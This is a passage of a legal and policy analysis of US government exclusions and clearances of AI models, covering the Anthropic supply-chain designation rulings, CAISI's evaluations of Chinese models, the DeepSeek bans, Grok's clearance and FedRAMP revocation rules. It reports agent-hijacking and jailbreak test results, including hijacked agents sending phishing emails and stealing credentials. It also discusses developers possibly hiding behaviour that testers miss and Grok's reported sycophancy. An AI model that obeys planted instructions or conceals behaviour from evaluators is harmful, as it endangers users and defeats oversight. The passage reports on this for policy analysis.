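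She also found that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael's memorandum was ready on Monday, and the formal designation followed on Tuesday. Before that week, the record contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. The government later held talks with Anthropic about using its newer Mythos model in sensitive work.

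Retaliation is a separate First Amendment ground. Anthropic has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. It argued that it would have, because the risk came from Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public statements.

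Lin rejected this for several reasons. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute reached the press. Both directives attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. She also cited the government's claim in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract, and inferred that accepting the term would not have protected the company. That inference seems weaker than her other reasons, since Hegseth had offered Anthropic that option on February 24.

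Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive and granted a permanent injunction. In *Hesai* the D.C. Circuit had sent the decision back to the agency without canceling it, because the errors were only procedural. Here the designation was also wrong in substance, and the government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic. Lin refused the government's request to pause the injunction for a week.

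Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. More importantly, although Anthropic won back its eligibility to compete, as in the milk supplier's case, the government does not have to buy anything from it. The Pentagon can still choose another vendor and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

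### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly, but the exclusion had been in force for almost seven months by the time they ruled.

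During those months the Pentagon gave Anthropic some of the process it had skipped. It sent a supplemental notice with supporting materials on March 19. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3. Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court combined the two petitions.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes extensively from the September opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems posed a risk covered by the statute. He read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. He wrote that the court had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

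Anthropic had argued, as it did before Lin, that it has no back door or remote off switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't be expected to keep using old models "trapped in amber". On this reasoning, the risk came from training, so it didn't matter that Anthropic couldn't change models already deployed.

This part of the decision has the widest reach because every AI developer shapes its models through training. If training counts as manipulation whenever it might deny the government a function it wants, most developers already meet much of the definition, and the rest depends on the agency head's judgment about whom to trust. In this case the majority had other evidence, including Anthropic's refusal of the term and an incident in which one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude.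 But a developer would struggle to tell from the opinion how much evidence beyond training an agency needs.

The point about old models also doesn't explain why testing the new ones would not be enough. In the case before Lin, the government's explanation was that AI models are opaque, so a harmful change might be hard to detect. This is a serious technical argument, but it applies to every vendor's models. That leaves trust in the developer as the only basis for distinguishing between them, and evaluating a model can't measure that trust.

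On less intrusive measures, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than undertake a slow and uncertain inquiry into every way that each of the military's main contractors might use Claude. On notice, it held that any mistake in claiming urgency was harmless. Anthropic had since had its chance to respond and had failed to persuade Hegseth, so it could no longer show that an earlier chance would have mattered. The majority also held that a hearing after the exclusion satisfied due process because of the need to move quickly.

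Under the harmless error ruling, an excluded developer that answers a late notice and loses may forfeit its complaint that the notice was late, but if it doesn't answer, it gives up its only chance to change the decision. The ruling also treats a response after the exclusion as equal to one before it. But Hegseth would have found it harder to reverse himself in June, after announcing publicly that his decision was final, than to listen in February.

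The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, mainly over the definition in section 4713. Because "manipulate" is listed there with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it too must mean something intentionally subversive and deceptive. On that reading, section 4713 would cover much the same conduct as section 3252. In her view, the law was not meant to reach "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

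### The government's case

Nobody disputes that the military can refuse to buy a product that comes with conditions. It is harder for the government to defend its claim that it also needed to remove Claude from its contractors' systems.

The Pentagon argues that once commanders build their operations around a model, a refusal at the wrong moment could cost lives. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that giving up its two restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", and it trains Claude to follow values the company chooses. According to Michael, Anthropic had also suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander might reasonably see that as a veto, even if Anthropic meant it as a concession.

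Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation abroad had raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. According to media reports in the record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software contractor, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. But the government held that it should not have to wait for a vendor to interfere before acting on such a warning.

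Testing may not reveal a behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden, because the developer could make it appear only in rare circumstances that testers are unlikely to try. Lawfare's account of the summary judgment hearing describes this worry as one about undisclosed guardrails, built in to enforce the company's own policies. Judges have little expertise in estimating such a risk, and they would not bear the consequences of guessing wrong.

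In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, agrees with Lin that invoking national security can't end judicial review. But he argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

The government also told Lin that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that existing rules seem to address it, such as the limit on subcontracts with debarred companies. But no agency had suspended Anthropic or proposed to debar it, and even if one had, the exemption for off-the-shelf products might have covered Claude. The government's point is therefore stronger than her answer suggests, although the Pentagon could probably write a ban on Claude into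 its sensitive contracts without calling Anthropic a security threat.

These arguments make a stronger case for replacing Claude than for the way the Pentagon did it. They don't explain why Claude could stay in use for six more months if the danger was too urgent for a warning letter. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction to the D.C. Circuit in March.

### Where the two courts differ

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The two rulings can both be right on the question of definition. A company that openly enforces its terms is hardly an adversary trying to subvert a system, but it could be a person who "manipulates" a product if that word doesn't require a bad motive.

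The same Constitution applies in both cases, so the statutes can't explain the rest of the disagreement between the courts. Lin found no urgency and held that Anthropic should have had notice before the exclusion. The D.C. Circuit held that notice afterward was enough because speed was necessary. Lin would not presume that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, but the D.C. Circuit treated the failed request for reconsideration as showing that the outcome would have been the same.

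The two courts' records overlapped heavily. In both, Michael's memorandum was the main statement of reasons, though the D.C. Circuit could also consider the exchange between March and June. Lin's case included the president's and Hegseth's directives, which attacked Anthropic's ideology, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion under section 4713. This difference explains some of the courts' disagreement about retaliation.

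The two courts largely agreed about the technology. Neither found that Anthropic had tried to interfere with a military system or planned to, and both accepted that the company influences Claude through training. They mainly disagreed about how much the government must show before a court accepts its judgment. Judge Lin said that even with maximum deference she needed some articulable reason to suspect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit needed only a reason to think that Anthropic's control over its product might deny the military something it wanted, and it left the Secretary to weigh that risk.

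### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling. *Hesai* is probably the most difficult circuit precedent for the majority, because it requires the government to give notice before labeling a company a security risk unless there is a specific need for haste.

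Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority's reading of the statute in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objecting that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

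The full court had not ruled on the request by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an alternative they could adopt. In the Ninth Circuit, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Unless a court rules otherwise, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713, while Lin's injunction protects its right to sell to the civilian agencies that the president had told to stop using Claude.

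## US government tests of DeepSeek and Grok

Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain without failing a test. US agencies did test models from two other developers, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI. A government evaluation found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, but many agencies and states had already banned them for other reasons. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, cleared xAI's chatbot Grok in September 2025, although officials later warned that it was unsafe.

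### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without sending data to the company. CAISI evaluated three of these models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and released the results on September 30, 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarized them in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

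One test covered agents, which are models that use tools such as email on a user's behalf. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

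CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the US models. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

The hijacking figure is hard to interpret because NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12 percent of attempts against 1 percent, or 60 percent against 5, and a buyer might accept the first risk but not the second. The summary also doesn't give the number of attempts or requests in any of these tests. For a sense of scale, CAISI used 30 malicious cyber requests when it tested another Chinese model in 2026, so a single response could move the score by more than three percentage points.

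MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's warnings that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model did not imply an endorsement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, was less cautious, saying the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency that excluded DeepSeek because of the evaluation would have to defend CAISI's more cautious account, since the test data don't support conclusions about foreign AI in general.

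### The critics and CAISI's later methods

Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes models without the usual refusals, so he has a stake in the argument. He objected that CAISI had no evidence of back doors or spyware in the weights, relied on private benchmarks that nobody can reproduce, and did not test US models for American bias. He also complained that it compared DeepSeek with heavily safety-tuned commercial products instead of other open models.

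Some of this criticism is wrong or overstated. CAISI did include one open model, gpt-oss, though a single model is weak evidence of whether the weaknesses are typical of open models or particular to DeepSeek. A security test also doesn't need to find a back door, because an agent that is easy to hijack endangers its user even if its developer meant no harm.

Hartford's argument is stronger when he distinguishes using DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China, from running the weights on one's own machine, which does not. He thinks the evaluation conflated the two by counting downloads of the weights while warning about national security.

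CAISI does not appear to have answered him directly, but its later work addresses some of these complaints. Before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks, so it could not later pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it had configured the model correctly. The evaluation also provides a fair argument for private tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's set, which included some private tasks, it was about eight months behind.

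Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, disputed the eight-month gap. They argued that three of the nine benchmarks produced most of it, and that each had a problem. CAISI ran only part of a hacking benchmark on V4 and estimated the rest statistically, kept a programming benchmark private, and scored an abstract reasoning benchmark differently from its public leaderboard. They also said that CAISI's simple, standardized setup understates what models can do with the software they normally run in. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, estimates the gap at three to seven months.

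CAISI's published scores support their point about the three benchmarks. V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the three and by no more than 7 on the other six. The three results could still be right, since several of the other benchmarks were too easy for both models to reveal much difference, and private tasks are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. But a developer that saw only the overall figure would not know which three results to challenge.

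The V4 evaluation covered only capability and cost, so it is not evidence that the model is unsafe. Officials can hold either low or high capability scores against a Chinese developer. In 2025, NIST listed DeepSeek's weaker performance, including on hacking tasks, among its shortcomings. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China treated a newer Chinese model's strong hacking skills as a danger, because anyone can strip the safeguards from public weights for a few thousand dollars. Both concerns are reasonable, but an agency should have to say which one it is acting on.

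### Later tests of Chinese models

The safety results have also become more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed US ones. It refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

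The implications of these results for an exclusion depend on who is excluding the model and why. An agency that wants an assistant for its own staff should care most about hijacking, where GLM-5.2 did well. Refusals matter more to a regulator worried about criminals, but a good refusal score is little reassurance for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals.

Z.ai could object that CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on CAISI's own servers, but tested the US models through cloud services with their developers' extra filters switched on. CAISI acknowledged that testing through Z.ai's own service might give different results. It could reasonably reply that people who download the weights get the model without such filters. But an agency might add its own filters, and would then be using a safer system than the one CAISI tested.

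The censorship results depend on language. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with an expanded set of questions. In Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. A US agency that excluded the model for censorship based on the Chinese score would be relying on a test in a language its staff would rarely use with the model.

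*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, tested a later Moonshot model. K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of 10 attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes pointed out that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

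### The bans on DeepSeek

Most of the bans came in early 2025, months before CAISI published anything about DeepSeek.

| Who | What the ban covers | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, January 31, 2025 | State devices | Chinese espionage |
| New York, February 10, 2025 | State networks and devices | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| Navy and Commerce Department, early 2025 | Government devices | Privacy and security, with data stored in China |
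| Congress, defense act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon, and contractors' work for defense and intelligence agencies | The developer's identity, country and ownership |

Texas banned DeepSeek along with the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and several stock-trading apps, according to Government Technology. Governor Greg Abbott spoke of protecting infrastructure, intellectual property and personal information from Chinese espionage. Trading apps have no language model to jailbreak, so a safety test can hardly be the reason for the whole list. StateScoop compared the state bans, including Virginia's, with the earlier wave of TikTok bans. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* also lists Iowa, Tennessee, Alabama, South Dakota, Arkansas and Georgia, and notes that DeepSeek sends users' chats and uploaded files to servers in China, according to its own privacy policy.

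Federal agencies gave similar reasons. The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* attributes the Navy and Commerce Department bans to privacy and security concerns. National Law Review's *Texas AG Investigates DeepSeek + List of Banned Countries Expands* (2025) adds the Pentagon and NASA to the list of agencies with bans.

Of the reasons in the table, an evaluation of the model could confirm or refute only New York's concern about censorship. Data storage depends on DeepSeek's service, so the company could dispute that concern by showing where its servers are or fix it by moving them, but retraining the model would make no difference. An agency that runs the weights on its own computers avoids the problem, so a ban based on data location is poorly suited to that use.

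After CAISI's evaluation, Congress restricted AI based on its source, not its test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1532, which bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. DeepSeek would still be covered if it scored better on the hijacking test. The law firm Freshfields says the restrictions also apply to contractors' work for defense and intelligence agencies, and that contractors will have to look into the origins and ownership of the AI they use.

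The strongest argument for judging models by origin instead of test results is that tests can miss things. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models' security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, a good result can't fully reassure a buyer. The government made a similar argument about hidden behavior in Claude, but a ban based on origin at least gives developers a clear rule. However, it also excludes any Chinese model that is acceptably safe, and the developer has no way to prove the mistake.

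### Getting off the list under the No Adversarial AI Act

The *No Adversarial AI Act*, a pending bill introduced by U.S. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters in June 2025, would extend the exclusion of AI by country of origin across the executive branch. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that deals with supply chain risks, would list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary" and update the list at least every 180 days. Agency heads would then have to consider excluding listed products.

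A product's owner could seek its removal from the list only on the ground that no foreign adversary produced or developed it. The owner would certify this and supply supporting information. The council would review the submission and, if it agreed, issue its own certification. Even then, under the bill, the council "may" remove the product but does not have to. The bill sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal from a refusal.

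This would help a developer that the council had misidentified. DeepSeek could not qualify by fixing a security flaw, moving its data or passing every CAISI test. Selling the model to an American company might not help either, because the sale would not change who developed it. The bill also doesn't specify how to treat a US company's product built on DeepSeek's weights, which may be the hardest of the common cases.

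A private Chinese company could try to exploit an oddity in the bill's drafting. The bill defines a "foreign adversary" as a country and uses a separate term, "foreign adversary entity", for companies based in such a country or at least 20 percent owned from one. The list and the delisting route use the term "foreign adversary", so a company might certify that no country had developed its model. The council would probably reject this reading, since the bill elsewhere refers to listed AI that foreign adversary entities provide.

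Listing would not by itself ban a product. The bill directs agency heads to use at least their powers under section 4713, the statutory basis for Anthropic's surviving designation, so a listed developer would normally get notice and a chance to respond before an agency excluded it. Agencies could also make exceptions, including for research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical functions. A developer's best option might be to persuade an individual agency that it needs the model.

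Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)* (2025) lists the House version as under deliberation. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Grok's clearance

CAISI's 2025 comparison left out Grok, as MeriTalk noted, so it doesn't show whether Grok was safer than DeepSeek. But there was public reason for caution about Grok, which praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X in July 2025. xAI apologized and blamed a faulty code update, which it said it had removed. The same month, the Pentagon gave xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's agreement.

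GSA reviewed Grok and cleared it in September. On September 25, GSA announced that federal agencies could buy access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents each, in a deal running until March 2027. The announcement included no test results.

In late February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability. Some at GSA considered it too ready to agree with its users and too easy to manipulate or corrupt with bad data. GSA's head, Ed Forst, had taken concerns about Grok to the White House.

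The Pentagon had agreed that same week to allow Grok in classified settings. xAI had accepted the "any lawful use" condition that Anthropic refused. Hegseth had said in January that he wanted the world's leading AI models on all the department's networks, classified and unclassified. That is a reason to have several suppliers, but it doesn't address a warning that one of them is easy to manipulate.

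The warnings don't prove that GSA's clearance was wrong. The officials may have tested a different version or applied a stricter standard than the September reviewers. A model can also be good enough for drafting letters but unsuitable for classified work. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Critics of the clearance had to rely on persuasion, since none of their letters required the government to make a decision. In August 2025, a coalition led by the advocacy group Public Citizen wrote to the White House budget office asking it to keep Grok out of the government. The coalition argued that Grok's record was incompatible with President Trump's order requiring agencies to buy truthful and ideologically neutral models. It wrote again in early 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualized images of real people without their consent. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren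 sent Hegseth questions about the Pentagon's agreement, and the following March she asked him about Grok's access to classified networks.

### The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok over the same images on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia followed on January 11. Neither government needed a benchmark, because users were already posting the images.

Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8 demanding safeguards. It found their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. X announced on January 14 that it had restricted Grok's ability to edit images of real people in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after the company added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after X sent a letter describing the steps it was taking. Indonesia made access conditional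 and kept the right to block Grok again.

These exclusions were unusually easy for the companies to answer. Each government objected to something specific that the company could change, and said what it required before it would restore the service. The companies also had a strong reason to cooperate, since they were losing users in both countries. Verification was the weak point, because a letter of undertakings shows only what a company has promised, and someone still has to check whether the new filters work.

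### Who can challenge a clearance, and what publication would change

If GSA had rejected Grok as unsafe and shared that finding across the government, xAI could at least have argued that it had lost a protected liberty interest. People worried by GSA's decision to clear Grok have no equivalent claim. To sue in federal court, they would normally have to show a concrete injury that the decision caused and that the court could remedy. A general objection to unsafe AI in government isn't enough. Someone might qualify if an agency relied on Grok and wrongly cut off their benefits, but only after the harm had happened, and they would have to know that the agency had used Grok.

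Rival developers are sometimes better placed to sue, because a lost contract is a concrete injury. But they will bring the cases that are worth money to them, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety. An agency that expects lawsuits over exclusions and none over clearances has a reason to clear models whose safety is doubtful.

Publishing test results would make the other checks more useful, though it would not give the public standing. If GSA published its review, senators and journalists could see which version of Grok it tested, what the pass mark was, and whether the later warnings contradicted the review or concerned something it never covered. Anyone can already request such records under the Freedom of Information Act without showing an injury, but agencies can withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets. Publication might also help xAI, which has had to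 defend Grok against press accounts of internal warnings and could respond more precisely to a published score.

Publishing an evaluation lets an excluded developer find mistakes in it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives the version, settings and number of attacks, so outsiders can tell that the US models had extra filters. Publication helps DeepSeek much less, because most of the bans would stand even if CAISI withdrew its evaluation.

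If agencies published everything about their tests, developers could train their models on the prompts, and criminals could reuse the attacks that worked. Agencies could avoid most of that harm by publishing the model version, settings, number of trials, scores and pass mark, and showing the prompts and responses to the developer in confidence.

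## FedRAMP authorization and federal AI contract terms

An AI service can also lose federal customers because of the security of the cloud system it runs on. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by GSA, reviews cloud services for federal use and lists them on a public site, the Marketplace. Agencies mostly use the leading AI models as cloud services, so a developer that loses FedRAMP authorization can lose many customers at once. Authorization does not guarantee federal business, however, since Claude's 2025 authorization did not prevent the Pentagon's later designations.

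### What FedRAMP checks, and who decides

In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its approval a "certification". Each agency still has to issue its own "authorization to operate" before using a service.

FedRAMP has four classes of certification. Classes B, C and D match the older low, moderate and high impact levels, and Class A is an entry level. For the three higher classes, FedRAMP (2026) requires an assessment by an independent firm that it recognizes, normally completed within the previous three months. FedRAMP then decides whether to certify the service. On the older agency path, a sponsoring agency must authorize the service first.

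The assessment concerns security controls, such as logging changes, restricting network traffic and managing accounts properly. One indicator covers "training", but this means security training for the provider's employees.

Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023), other agencies must presume that the assessment is adequate for their own authorizations. But each agency remains responsible for its own information security, and its head can find a "demonstrable need" for additional security requirements. The presumption ends on December 23, 2027 unless Congress extends the *FedRAMP Authorization Act* (2022), which repeals itself on that date.

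This protects a developer from having to prove the same security controls to every agency. FedRAMP's 2026 rules also forbid agencies to demand extra information or materials without a demonstrable need, and require them to notify FedRAMP when they make such a demand. Read literally, the rule could cover a request for a model's safety evaluation results, although its heading refers only to security requirements.

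### From a missed duty to revocation

FedRAMP attaches different consequences to different rules, and not every case goes through every step. The usual order is:

1. Monitoring. The provider reports vulnerabilities and incidents, and meets its agency customers for regular reviews. For the most serious incidents, it must send updates every three hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).
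2. Notice of a problem. In any urgent message, FedRAMP (2026) must specify what the provider has to do, by when, and what will happen if it doesn't. An agency with concerns likely to end its own authorization must notify FedRAMP, but the rules say only that it "should" notify the provider.
3. Corrective action plan. The provider sets out how and when it will fix the problem. If it has failed to follow the incident rules, it gets a three-month grace period.
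4. Public remediation. FedRAMP labels the service "In Remediation" on the Marketplace, but it remains certified.
5. Suspension or revocation. FedRAMP can suspend the certification for failure to act on an urgent message, or revoke it if the provider doesn't correct the problem.

Agencies can also suspend or revoke the authorizations they issue. FedRAMP's *ConMon Performance Management*, kept only for reference since June 2026, recommends a more detailed procedure. If five or more high-impact vulnerabilities stay open for over 30 days, the agency should require at least a written explanation, and after 60 days a corrective action plan. If the plan fails, the agency can suspend its authorization, then revoke it and move its data to another service.

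Under this procedure, the agency first tells the provider what it intends to do, and the provider can rebut it. The same official then decides. If the problem is severe enough, the official can skip these steps and act immediately.

Some of the recommended minimums are odd. A corrective action plan is the minimum both for deliberately manipulating security scans and for delivering an annual assessment plan late. The agency can respond more severely to the manipulation, and falsified records might also justify suspending the whole company under the contractor rules.

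A test in July 2026 shows how the current process works. FedRAMP emailed every certified provider to check that someone was reading its security inbox, and warned that not responding would lead to revocation. According to FedRAMP (2026), 652 services responded and 10 did not. FedRAMP emailed the providers that had not responded four more times and asked their agency customers for help. On July 22 it published the names of the 10 services, including some from Accenture Federal Services and Forcepoint. The providers had until August 4 to submit a plan, or FedRAMP would revoke their certifications the next day.

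FedRAMP reported in April 2026 that only 80 percent of services had responded to an earlier test. The threat of revocation probably explains part of the improvement, but the repeated reminders may also have helped.

Unlike a company proposed for debarment, these 10 services stayed certified during the two weeks they had to respond, but the publicity was immediate. Providers that had only responded late could avoid being named by submitting a plan on time.

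### Appeals and getting back on the list

FedRAMP's 2026 statement of its own responsibilities includes no appeal against revocation, no independent reviewer and no standard of proof. Its rules for agencies don't provide an appeal either. A provider can make its case in a corrective action plan, but it has to persuade the same program that proposed to revoke its certification. To get a review by anyone else, it would probably have to sue GSA under the deferential arbitrary and capricious standard.

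The closest thing to reconsideration is the "special review" described in *M-24-15 Section VI. Continuous Monitoring*, a 2024 policy from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The FedRAMP Board must approve the review, and an interagency working group conducts it and recommends changes. The provider has no right to demand a review, and the policy doesn't mention any chance for the provider to respond to the group's report.

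This matters little when the question is whether a provider answered an email, but more when the provider says it has fixed a flaw and FedRAMP disagrees.

It is also unclear how a provider can return after losing its authorization. In March 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed a fixed sequence for providers that fail to hold monthly monitoring meetings or share the required data. The first two failures would bring a corrective action plan and a notice to all agencies, and the third would add public remediation. A fifth would bring revocation and at least six months off the Marketplace, after which the provider could seek a full new assessment. The provider would need 12 months without a failure to clear its record. FedRAMP's June notice on the outcome of the proposal doesn't mention this sequence. The final rules contain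 one permanent exclusion, for assessors that lose their recognition twice.

### The redesign and the priority list for AI

FedRAMP began a redesign called 20x in March 2025, mainly to replace long documents with automated checks. A Class C service on the 20x path needs at least two automated ways to check each security indicator, and a Class D service needs four. FedRAMP announced in June, in *Propelling Change* (2026), that 20x was no longer a pilot, and the first full Class C certification followed in early November. The older path, Rev5, closes to new applicants in June 2027. In *Time for a Change*, Crowell & Moring expects existing Rev5 approvals to end by the end of 2028.

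Providers can lose their FedRAMP certification under new vulnerability rules without becoming any less secure. The rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, almost six months earlier than planned, because the old monthly scans don't satisfy a directive that the government's cybersecurity agency issued in June. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

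FedRAMP published criteria for prioritizing AI services in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to the priority list on September 2 (FedRAMP, 2026). The priority track is for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP reviews these services sooner, which is valuable when rivals are also waiting, but it doesn't add a test of the model's behavior. A developer left off the list would have a weak due process claim because it would have lost only a place in the queue.

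### Patching a server and retraining a model

Graduated correction suits an ordinary security flaw, such as an unpatched server. The provider knows what is wrong and can usually fix it quickly, and a new scan shows whether the fix worked. Giving the provider a few weeks to fix the flaw avoids many false exclusions, and agencies know about the risk in the meantime.

A model that gives dangerous help is harder to fix this way. After retraining, it may refuse the prompts in the test but still answer similar ones, and it may perform worse at something else. If the developer runs one version for all its customers, both the improvement and any new fault reach every agency at once.

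OMB's 2024 policy makes this more difficult because it says providers should generally be able to deploy changes without advance approval. That is sensible for security patches, since waiting for approval leaves the vulnerability open, but an updated model could behave quite differently from the one the agency tested. FedRAMP can make a provider delay significant changes or submit them for approval first, as a condition of a corrective action plan. An agency might also ask the developer to restore an earlier version that doesn't have the same fault while the developer works on the problem.

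The larger difficulty is that FedRAMP tests security controls, not model behavior. A service could protect customers' data and still run a model that invents facts or helps with a cyberattack. The officials' complaint that Grok agreed too readily with users, for example, falls outside the program.

Agent hijacking is a borderline case, because FedRAMP could plausibly treat it as a vulnerability in the service. But the older triggers depend on the number of separate vulnerabilities and how long each has been open, and it isn't obvious how to count attacks on a model when a small change in wording may produce another working attack.

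### "Unbiased AI" and GSA's standard clause

Contracts are currently a more direct way for an agency to act on a model's behavior. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" directs agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty.

OMB's memorandum M-26-04, issued that December, turned these principles into purchasing rules. As McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* explains, agencies must put compliance terms in new language model contracts and, where practicable, in existing contracts before extending them. Agencies also had to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

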